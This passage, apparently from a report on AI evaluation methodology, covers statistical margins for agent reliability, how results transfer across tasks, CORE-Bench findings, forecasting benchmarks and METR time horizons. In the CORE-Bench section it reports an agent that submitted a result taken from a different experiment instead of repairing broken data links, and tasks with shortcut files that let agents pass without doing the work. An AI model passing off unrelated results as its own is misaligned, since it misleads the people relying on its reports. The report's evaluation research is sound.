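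The way Google selected its questions might exaggerate this weakness. However, *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions. The benchmark was designed to establish, without relying on model results, that people could solve these questions. A model that reliably solves a Blocksworld problem from a PDDL file may therefore be much less reliable when it has to read the starting position from a photograph.

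The exam provides less evidence about symbolic tasks, because only eight of its 136 families test the manipulation of symbols by rule and three test general arithmetic. A model that passed all eight symbolic families could still have a substantial failure rate on other symbolic families.

### How many runs and tasks a claim needs

More runs show how much an agent varies on the same tasks, while more tasks show how well a result holds for new tasks of the same kind. How far one can replace the other depends on the agent. The formula given earlier for variants of one template also works for repeated runs. T tasks with K runs each are worth TK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent attempts, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. It is 1 for the steady agent and 0 for the erratic one. At 80% accuracy and five runs per task, the 95% margins of error are:

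| Agent | 26 tasks, as in τ-bench | 165 tasks, as in GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Steady (ρ = 1) | ±15 points | ±6 points |
| In between (ρ = 0.5) | ±12 points | ±5 points |
| Erratic (ρ = 0) | ±7 points | ±3 points |

The four extra runs of the steady agent do not improve the estimate of its accuracy, but they are the only way to find out that it is steady.

A confidence interval for pass^4 is a little harder to compute. The usual estimate of pass^4 for a task is the share of all possible groups of four runs that contain only successes. Five runs give five possible groups of four, so a task scores 1 with five successes, 1/5 with four, and 0 with fewer.

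Suppose an agent attempts each of 26 tasks five times. It succeeds on all five attempts for 16 tasks, on four attempts for each of another five tasks, and on fewer than four for each of the remaining five.

1. The estimate of pass^4 is (16 × 1 + 5 × 0.2 + 5 × 0) / 26 = 0.65.
2. The standard deviation of the 26 task scores is 0.45.
3. The standard error is 0.45 / √26 = 0.088.
4. The 95% interval is 0.65 ± 1.96 × 0.088, or roughly 48% to 83%.

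The agent might succeed four times in a row on fewer than half of such tasks, or on more than four-fifths. The tester would need a little over 300 tasks to reduce the margin of error to five percentage points.

Outcome consistency needs a correction when there are few runs, because an erratic agent can look steady by luck. With five runs, the formula in the table of four concerns gives the erratic agent 0.49 on average, although its true value is 0.36. Replacing the measured value C with (5C − 1)/4 removes this bias. Without the correction, differences between agents look about a fifth smaller than they are.

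Claims of very high reliability need far more data. Five successes in five runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 55% on that task, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts with no failures, and for 99.9% about 3,000. If the claim covers a whole task family, those attempts should be on different tasks.

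Even then, the interval applies only to new tasks drawn in the same way as the test tasks. No number of extra runs on airline bookings would have shown that discrimination was not improving on GAIA.

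## Carrying results from one kind of task to another

Suppose a delivery firm wants an agent to plan its routes. In a test on ordinary days, the agent produces a working plan 97% of the time. But only 60% of the firm's days resemble the test. Another 30% are much busier, and on the remaining 10%, customers make requests that no plan can satisfy.

### What follows without any assumptions

Let w be the share of the target work that resembles the test, and r the success rate on the test. That share contributes w·r to overall success. On the rest of the work, the agent could fail every time or succeed every time, so overall success lies between

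w·r and w·r + (1 − w)

With w = 0.6 and r = 0.97, the range is 58% to 98%. It is 40 points wide because the firm has not tested 40% of its work. If the 97% comes from 100 test days, sampling error widens the range to about 55% to 99%. Testing 10,000 ordinary days would remove almost all of that extra width, but the range would still be about 40 points wide.

Testing the agent on a few tasks from the untested share helps much more. If the firm tries it on 20 randomly chosen days from the other 40% and it succeeds on 14, its true success rate on such days is probably between 48% and 85%. That would put its overall success rate between about 77% and 92%.

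Statisticians call this approach partial identification. They report the range that the data allow instead of a single estimate. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) estimates such ranges for carrying results from a study's sample to a different target. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) does so for a model that nobody has tried in practice, using trials of other models in the cases where they make the same prediction as the new one.

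Often nobody can test the remaining tasks, because they don't exist yet or their answers will take years to arrive. We can then narrow the range only by assuming something about those tasks. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that any claim about the probability of future success needs such assumptions, and that a benchmark average is hard to interpret if nobody can justify them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of automated driving, where engineers evaluate a car for particular roads, weather and traffic. The resulting claim applies only to those conditions, and extending it to others takes more evidence.

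Suppose the firm has good reason to think that busy days need the same abilities as ordinary ones, and that the agent will succeed on at least 80% of them. The bottom of the range then rises from 58% to 82%. Applying the same 80% to the impossible days would raise the bottom to 90%, but the firm has no basis for doing so. Recognising that no plan exists seems to need a different ability from judging which actions are allowed, and a test of only solvable days does not measure whether the agent can recognise this.

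### The case for a general ability

There is considerable evidence that different benchmarks measure shared abilities. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. They used factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. A single factor explained 75% of the variance. Each benchmark's correlation with that factor was above 0.76, so the factor explains at least 58% of the variance in each benchmark's scores (0.76² ≈ 0.58). *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a similar result from 2024, in which the scores of 591 models on 12 tests had an average pairwise correlation of 0.73.

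In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) divided mathematics into 35 abilities, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving, and labelled each question in three benchmarks with the abilities it requires. They then estimated the abilities of 41 models from one benchmark and used these estimates to predict which questions each model would get right on another.

They scored the predictions with AUC, the same measure used for discrimination in confidence reports, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks. This is good evidence that something carries over between mathematics tests, but the comparison with simpler methods is weak. One of those methods gave every question the same prediction, the model's overall accuracy, and so had to score exactly 0.5. A method that predicted whether each answer was correct from how difficult models generally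 find the topic would have been harder to beat.

### Why rankings carry over better than success rates

A high correlation between two benchmarks means that models that do well on one tend to do well on the other, even if one benchmark is much harder. If three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on one test and 50%, 40% and 30% on another, the correlation is perfect, but anyone who expected the same success rates on both would be wrong by 40 points.

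In item response theory, a test on family A measures only how a model's ability compares with the difficulty of A's tasks. If the tasks in family B are four units harder on the same scale, a model that succeeds on 88% of A's tasks will succeed on only 12% of B's. Results from A don't measure the difficulty of B, even if both families depend on exactly the same ability.

If other models have already attempted B, their scores show how hard it is, and a new model's score on A can then predict its score on B reasonably well. There are no such scores for a family that no model has attempted. Zhang and colleagues set the difficulty of every new question to a default value of 0.5, which is enough to predict which questions will be harder for a model, but not how many it will get right.

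Even rankings carry over only roughly. A factor that explains 75% of the variance leaves 25% unexplained, so the typical prediction error is half the standard deviation of the scores (√0.25 = 0.5). If the standard deviation is 20 points, predictions will typically be off by about ten. They can separate strong models from weak ones but can't rank five leading models that are within five points of one another.

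### What the general factor measures

The correlations also don't show what the benchmarks measure. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that its scores should then correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities, and only with those. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) gives the example that reasoning scores should be related to working memory but not to social intelligence. Averaging more reasoning benchmarks does not guarantee this pattern. A strong general factor makes the pattern hard to show, because nearly every score correlates with every other.

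Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor mostly reflects model size. The data were 4,395 models' scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. A standard analysis found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it. When Kearns converted the scores to a log-odds scale and took model size into account, the analysis instead produced two large factors, which explained 41% and 36%, and a smaller one.

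However, converting the scores produced almost the same split (41% and 37%) without any information about size, so the number of factors depends on how researchers express the scores. This result doesn't show that general ability disappears once size is known, and size explained less than half of the variation in the original factor.

Kearns also measured how well abilities estimated from 18 of the tasks predict scores on the remaining one. The method used the lowest 80% of the scores on that task to learn how it relates to the abilities, then predicted the highest 20%. Its errors were much smaller than those of predictions from model size alone, but they varied widely between tasks. Leaving guessing aside, a prediction of 80% would typically mean a true score between 75% and 84% on a task about reading a table of penguins, but between 26% and 98% on a task about working out when events happened.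 Predicting results on an entirely new task family is harder still, because there are no scores from it to learn from.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. These tasks were more varied than the ten benchmarks that produced a single factor, and included summarising, answering legal questions and judging the tone of film reviews. Some of the eight factors are weak. The one for social and ethical judgement has no correlation above 0.38 with any task, so it explains at most 14% of the variance in scores on any task.

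Their most useful finding for estimating w is that similar-looking tasks can depend on different factors. Two sentence-comparison tasks from the same well-known collection depended on different factors, while a summarising task and a mathematics task shared one. A tester who counts work as resembling the test because it has the same format or subject may therefore set w too high.

### A skill profile that failed to transfer

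A profile of separate skills should in principle transfer to a new task better than a single score, because a tester can match the profile to the skills the task needs. In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built such profiles for 3,811 models. A language model listed the skills needed for each of 9,523 questions, and a program grouped the listed skills into 100 broader ones. A statistical model then estimated how well each of the 3,811 models had mastered each skill.

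To test transfer, the researchers left two benchmarks out of the training data. MuSR asks for multi-step reasoning about stories, such as working out who committed a murder. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. For each question, SkillEval chose the model that it predicted was most likely to answer correctly:

| Benchmark left out | Random model | Strongest model overall | SkillEval's choice | SkillEval's choice when trained on all five benchmarks |
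|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 41.5% | 46.7% | 47.0% | 54.4% |
| IFEval | 43.7% | 73.1% | 41.0% | 82.0% |

On MuSR, SkillEval did no better than always choosing the strongest model, so the detailed profile added practically nothing. Arda and colleagues still describe the transfer to MuSR as successful, and attribute it to the skills that MuSR shares with BIG-Bench Hard, which was in the training data. On IFEval, SkillEval did slightly worse than choosing a model at random.

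Missing skills explain only part of the failure on IFEval. Fourteen of its 62 skills had no training questions, but only 23% of its questions needed any of those skills. Another likely reason is that the profiles mostly reflected which parts of the benchmarks a model was good at, rather than skills it could use elsewhere. A model's estimated skill helped predict its accuracy on new questions that needed that skill, even after the researchers controlled for its overall accuracy. But when they controlled for its accuracy on each of 38 subtasks, the correlation between estimated skill and accuracy on those questions fell to 0.02.

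The SkillEval study also made the kind of comparison that the mathematics study lacked. When SkillEval gave every new model the same average profile, it predicted individual answers with an AUC of 0.68. Adding 7,618 of the model's own answers raised this only to 0.69. Nearly all of its predictive success therefore came from information about which questions are hard, rather than about what a particular model can do.

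The ranking of models carried over much better than the profiles. The model that was strongest on the three training benchmarks beat a randomly chosen model by 29 points on IFEval, a very different test. Success rates did not carry over. In the main experiment, the strongest single model answered 81% of IFEval questions correctly but only 37% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

### CORE-Bench: the same task in new fields

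CORE-Bench provides more encouraging evidence because it changes the subject of the tasks and keeps nearly everything else the same. In its hardest version, an agent receives the code and data behind a scientific paper, and must get the code running without instructions and then answer questions about the results.

#### Correcting the test

When agents began to score close to 100%, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, examined records of the agents' actions. They found errors in 15 tasks, including wrong official answers and tasks that no one could solve. Another 20 tasks had shortcuts, such as a file that already contained the answer, so an agent could succeed without running the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these problems.

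The researchers corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones. The result, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. Scores stayed high, with the best agent solving all 39 tasks and several others solving 38.

#### New fields

A second set of 19 tasks, CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution"), comes mostly from engineering and physics, with two tasks each from economics and computer science. Twelve agents attempted both sets, all using OpenAI's coding-agent scaffold, Codex CLI, with various GPT-5 models and settings. They averaged 94% on v1.1 and 91% on the new set, so high accuracy largely carried over to new fields.

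The ranking of the agents did not carry over, and the correlation between their scores on the two sets was only about 0.06. One task out of 19 changes a score by five points, so when every agent is close to the maximum, chance largely decides the order. Success rates can therefore carry over better than rankings when scores are this high, contrary to the usual pattern.

The samples are small, so an agent that solved all 19 new tasks could have a true success rate as low as 83%, and one that solved 16 could have a rate anywhere from 62% to 95%. How the tasks were selected may also have raised the scores. After the 12 agents had run, the researchers looked for errors in the tasks that agents had failed, and removed five of those tasks. Broken tasks should be removed, but checking only the failed ones tends to remove errors that lower scores and leave those that raise them.

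#### A new scaffold

Changing the scaffold had a much larger effect than changing the field. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the v1.1 tasks in Codex CLI and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, a 44-point difference far too large to be due to chance. The agent that solved all 39 tasks was Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent, so CORE-Agent is not simply a bad scaffold. The same model solved 82.1% in OpenCode, another scaffold.

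In one example, GPT-5.4 had to run a program and report how accurately it classified data. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. The agent searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from a different experiment. In Codex CLI, the program crashed, but the agent found the cause, changed one setting and reran the program successfully. Across all the records, agents that repaired the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote it. Agents in Codex CLI chose repair much more often than those in CORE-Agent.

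A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds but fail different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both the CORE-Agent and OpenCode scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. A company that switched scaffolds because the scores matched would find that the agent failed some tasks it used to solve.

#### Confidence

Nadgir and colleagues then ran five of the Codex CLI agents five more times each and asked for their confidence after every task. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%. No agent's confidence distinguished its successes from its failures better than chance. Confidence fell when commands had produced errors, but the number of errors was unrelated to whether the agents succeeded. With so few failures, the study could have missed a modest ability to distinguish the two. Still, an operator could not have used these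 confidence reports to decide which results to check. Reliability trends differed between airline bookings and research tasks, and a tester likewise has to measure how well confidence predicts success separately for each kind of work.

#### Papers outside the benchmark

In a final experiment, five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 other papers. They made 25 attempts with an agent, GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI at its highest effort, and 25 without it. The attempts without the agent took about twice as long. The agent completed 19 of its 25 attempts (76%) without help, while the same set-up had scored 97.4% on v1.1. These figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers could step in and some of the papers may not have been fully reproducible. Earlier replicators had not fully reproduced two of the social science papers, and nobody had checked the machine learning papers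 beforehand. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study like this as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general.

### Comparing a test with its target

The delivery firm can now examine its 97% by comparing the test with its real work, feature by feature:

| Feature | In the test | In the firm's work | Threat to the 97% |
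|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | About 20 actions | About 100 on busy days | On busy days |
| Wording | Standard order forms | Customers' emails | Every day |
| Search | Handling deliveries one at a time always works | Deadlines may conflict on busy days; on some days no plan works | On busy and impossible days |
| Answer format | A complete route | A complete route | None |
| Tools | Map and calculator, in the same scaffold | The same | None |
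| Checking | A program rejects bad plans, and the agent gets up to five attempts | Drivers leave with the first plan | Every day |

Two of these features could have caused serious problems but do not. If the test had asked the agent to choose between four routes, its score would be weak evidence of how well it writes one. Even a model's rank can depend on the format. On 200 pattern puzzles, Haznitrama and colleagues found that Grok 4 Fast, with its reasoning switched off, beat GPT-5 by 15 points on multiple choice but trailed it by five when the models had to write their own answers. The firm would also have had to repeat the test if it had planned to use a different scaffold.

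Checking is the most serious difference. If attempts are independent and every day is equally hard, an agent that gets 50% of plans right at the first attempt has a 97% chance of producing a correct one within five (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97). Customers' emails may lower the success rate further, because they include irrelevant details and ambiguous requests. Both differences affect ordinary days too, so strictly speaking none of the firm's work resembles the test. The correct value of w is therefore 0, not 0.6, and the range is 0% to 100%.

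Both problems are easy to correct. The firm can limit its count to first attempts, which are already in its records, and repeat the test with real emails instead of the forms. If the success rate on ordinary days then falls to 85%, and w is back at 0.6, overall success is between 51% and 91%.

The firm can use the step-length formula as a rough guide for busy days. If errors build up at a constant rate, a day with five times as many steps succeeds 44% of the time (0.85⁵). If all failures come from misreading emails, and emails are no easier to misread on busy days, the rate stays at 85%. Using 44% and 85% as the limits for busy days, and leaving the impossible days at 0% to 100%, gives an overall range of about 64% to 87%. But the formula accounts only for the extra steps. If deadlines conflict on busy days, so that handling deliveries one at a time no longer works, the firm has no basis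 for the 44% and should go back to the overall range of 51% to 91% until it has tested some of those days.

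## Forecasting real events

Forecasts of real events take longer to test than the delivery firm's plans, which the firm could try on a busy day and judge by evening. No set of rules determines whether a central bank will cut interest rates next year, so a model has to weigh incomplete evidence and give a probability, and nobody learns the outcome for months. These differences make it hard to generalise reliability results from puzzles, mathematics or code to forecasting.

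### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for yes/no questions is the Brier score, which researchers also use to assess agents' confidence. For a forecast it is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and testers average them over many questions:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut rates in March? | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
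| Will the ceasefire last until June? | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Will the company go public this year? | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| **Average** | | | **0.18** |

Answering 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% will score 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 100% will score 0.30.

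A validator can reject a plan because of one illegal action, but one outcome can't show that a 70% forecast was wrong, since such events fail to happen three times in ten. Only a long record can separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose every event on a test has a 70% chance, and one model answers 70% while another answers 80%. The first model's average score will be only 0.01 better, and the tester needs about 320 independent questions to reduce the margin of error to that size. Real questions are often not independent, because a single election can affect dozens of them.

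Scores also depend on the questions. Someone who answers 5% to every question about events with a 5% chance will score about 0.05 without knowing anything about the individual cases. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), gives an example in which half the questions are like coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events but none about the coin tosses scores about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but cuts the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, does better, at about 0.10. A low average is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison on the same questions, a point that *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) also makes in its analysis of 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. (On a prediction market people bet on events,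 and the price of a bet serves as a probability.)

### How answers leak into tests on past events

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often test models on past events and try to restrict the models to information from before the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues show how later information still reaches the models.

The choice of questions for a test can reveal their answers. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 test with a known answer, that answer must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and 10% in another had this kind of flaw. Questions written from news reports after the event have a related problem, because they can contain details that nobody would have asked about in advance.

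Search engines also leak information about later events. A search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, returned pages about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. One page had the wrong date. Another probably was from before 2020, but the search engine seems to have ranked it highly because of the attack.

Models may also have information about events after their official training cutoff. GPT-4o's cutoff was October 2023, and it normally responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to November 15. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting.

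Even a small leak can matter. If a model scores 0.20 and leaked answers let it score a perfect 0 on a tenth of the questions, its average falls to 0.18. That drop of 0.02 equals the gap between the best model and the best human forecasters in late 2025. Paleka and colleagues argue that such tests cannot rule out inflated results, though they do not claim to have proved that leaks inflated any particular one. Asking about events that haven't happened yet avoids all three problems.

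### Why a sound test may not predict future accuracy

A test without leaks can still overstate how well a model will forecast other events, partly because the model may copy human forecasts. For example, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that finds the market price can match the crowd's forecast without making its own, but it could not do this on a question that no market covers.

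A high rank may also come from a lucky gamble. Suppose a test in September 2024 has 100 questions whose answers all depend on who wins that year's American presidential election, and each candidate has an even chance. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and scores 0.25. A gambler who treats one candidate's victory as certain scores either 0, which is perfect, or 1. If ten gamblers enter, five backing each candidate, five will get perfect scores whoever wins, and those scores won't predict how well they forecast the next election.

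The mix of topics also affects how far results generalise. In one count of 6,402 questions from ForecastBench, a widely used live test, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few fixed templates. Polymarket has many questions about sport and cryptocurrency prices. A good average score on either may not extend to other topics, such as public health.

Calibration can be as misleading for forecasts as it is for agents' confidence. Someone who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict who will be elected.

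### Checking whether forecasts agree with each other

One part of forecasting is a symbolic task. Probabilities have to obey exact rules, and a program can check them without waiting for the outcome. Suppose a model gives event A a probability of 0.6, gives B a probability of 0.5 if A happens, and gives 0.4 to both happening. The model contradicts itself, because the probability of both should be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Anyone who could bet with the model at these odds would make a certain profit:

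| Bet against the model | Paid or received now | If A and B happen | If only A happens | If A doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a $1 bet on both | +$0.40 | −$1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy a $1 bet on B, refunded if A doesn't happen | −$0.50 | +$1.00 | 0 | +$0.50 |
| Buy a $0.50 bet on A | −$0.30 | +$0.50 | +$0.50 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−$0.40** | **+$0.50** | **+$0.50** | **+$0.50** |

The profit is 10 cents in every case. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used guaranteed profits of this kind to measure how badly forecasts break ten rules of probability. They tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, and compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score on questions that had since resolved.

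More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, but the relationship depended heavily on the rule. For the rule about A and B above, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. With all ten rules combined, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. With so few models and so many rules, some of the highest correlations may be partly due to chance. Better models may also be more consistent and more accurate without one causing the other.

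The researchers then adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably improve their consistency on other rules or their accuracy.

We should expect this if consistency is only a by-product of good forecasting. A model that answers 50% to everything satisfies several of the rules, including the one about opposites, but its answers contain no information about the world. A model can even satisfy all the rules and be badly wrong. It might give A a probability of 0.1, B a probability of 0.2 if A happens, and both a probability of 0.02. These numbers are as consistent as 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and only evidence about A and B can show which set is closer to the truth. A validator has the same limitation when it accepts a correct plan for a wrongly translated goal.

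### Models against human forecasters

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that leading models seemed to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than experts. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported similar results from ForecastBench. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better). On questions from prediction markets, GPT-4.5 mostly copied the prices in its prompt, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

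By July 2026, language models had almost closed the gap with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this objection forcefully, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer.

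*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices they had received. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters and a Cassi system came closest. A system can therefore approach expert level on these questions by staying near the price, so matching experts on them is weak evidence of independent judgement.

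A tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus in early 2026 is better evidence, because people and bots answered the same 99 questions and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. A team of leading bots scored −1.25 against a team of ten professionals (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal accuracy. A year earlier, the bots had scored −20.03. However, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Combining forecasts helped the bots, so someone who relies on a single bot should expect somewhat less accurate forecasts than the team's.

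In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. Models are also competitive with betting markets in some fields. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a live test on 104 football matches, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.497 and the bookmakers' odds scored 0.498. The score is the sum of the squared errors for win, draw and loss, so lower is better, and giving each outcome a probability of one third would score 0.667. The seven models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.943, so agreement among them adds little reason for confidence.

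Together, these results show that the best AI systems forecast about as well as top humans on questions that resolve within a few months. Most of the leading systems supplement a model by searching for news, combining several forecasts and sometimes using private data. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimated in 2026 that general-purpose models were about six months behind these systems.

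This success may not extend to every kind of question, according to the same essay. In tests about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win an election, than on ordinary ones. Forecasts many years ahead are largely untested, and forecasts about AI itself have a poor record. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year at 5%, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September. A single outcome can't refute a 5% forecast, but forecasters had also underestimated AI progress in earlier years.

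### Whether other benchmarks predict forecasting skill

Forecasting can require exact reasoning, such as calculating how often something happened in the past, interpreting the precise conditions of a question and combining several probabilities. A model that often fails at such steps on puzzles will probably make avoidable mistakes in forecasts. But even a model that never fails at them can still choose the wrong historical comparison or miss a crucial news report. Agents can also be competitive while making some of these mistakes. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes that AI agents sometimes still misapply probability, and that their main advantage is the speed of their research. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

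A few studies have measured directly how benchmark scores relate to forecasting. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked models to rank 30 live Kickstarter projects by how much money they would raise. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome, compared with 0.45 for the best human. They then related the accuracy of 19 models to their scores on three benchmarks. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and had models forecast events in a simulated strategy game. In this table, a positive correlation means that models with better benchmark results made better forecasts:

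| Study | Benchmark | Forecasting task | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues, 2024 | MMLU (exam questions) | Questions from forecasting websites | 0.55 |
| The same | MMLU | Questions from news articles | 0.38 |
| Csaszar and colleagues | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Ranking Kickstarter projects | 0.30 |
| The same | MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | The same | 0.20 |
| The same | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | The same | 0.57 |
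| Merrill and colleagues | Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes/no questions | 0.45 |
| The same | Epoch Capabilities Index | Range of possible values, far ahead | −0.42 |

Csaszar and colleagues conclude that foresight depends on expert-level reasoning rather than on following algorithmic rules, because only Humanity's Last Exam scores had a statistically significant correlation with forecasting accuracy. With only 19 models, however, the true correlation between programming scores and accuracy could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the data can't show that programming matters less. The forecasting scores were also noisy. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 new projects, the new ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.54 with the original.

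The negative figure in the last row is more surprising, since it comes from the same simulated worlds as the positive one above it. The positive figure is for yes/no questions, such as whether a country's treasury will grow. The negative one is for questions where the model gives a range of values for the treasury, and the score penalises estimates that are far too high. Stronger models recognised rapid growth more accurately and expected more of it, so they made larger errors when a war or another shock ended it. The interval for the correlation is wide, from −0.72 to −0.02, but the pattern recurred in historical measles data, where stronger models did better two weeks ahead (0.64) and worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). In artificial data with steady rather than accelerating growth, stronger models did better even when the growth ended in a crash.

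These errors sometimes occurred even when a model's output included the relevant facts. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, its output mentioned that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation. But its forecast still followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

These studies relate forecasting to average benchmark scores. No study seems to relate it to reliability on puzzles, mathematics or code, such as the chance of solving the same task four times in a row. A high pass^4 in Blocksworld therefore can't be used to make a numerical prediction of a model's Brier score. To measure the relationship, researchers would have to run many models several times on fresh puzzles and on live questions, in the same scaffold and without market prices. They would also have to allow for training dates, because a model with more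 recent data can forecast better without reasoning any better.

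## Predicting performance in real work

A forecasting question specifies exactly what to predict, and the outcome eventually shows who was right. Most jobs are less clear-cut, so a test may leave out much of what makes them difficult. Several studies have compared models' test scores with their usefulness at work and found that the two can differ greatly.

### What changes between a test and a job

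Suppose a manager asks an assistant to find out why sales fell in the north and to write something short about it. The manager doesn't say which sales figures to use or how short the text should be. Some of the figures may be missing, and the colleague who has them may be slow to answer emails. No program can check whether the explanation is good. A mistake matters little if the manager only wants background for a meeting, but a great deal if the company closes an office because of it.

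Tests usually remove these difficulties. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a list by METR's own researchers of how their tasks differ from real ones. A program can score every METR task, none involves other agents, and few limit resources or punish mistakes. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Cognition, which sells a coding agent, describes similar gaps. In its experience, models struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints, and anticipate the long-term effects of their changes.

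### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known attempt to express test results in terms of work. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

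METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. One way to write such a curve is

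P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. For any other success rate s, the horizon is h × ((1 − s)/s)^(1/k).

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

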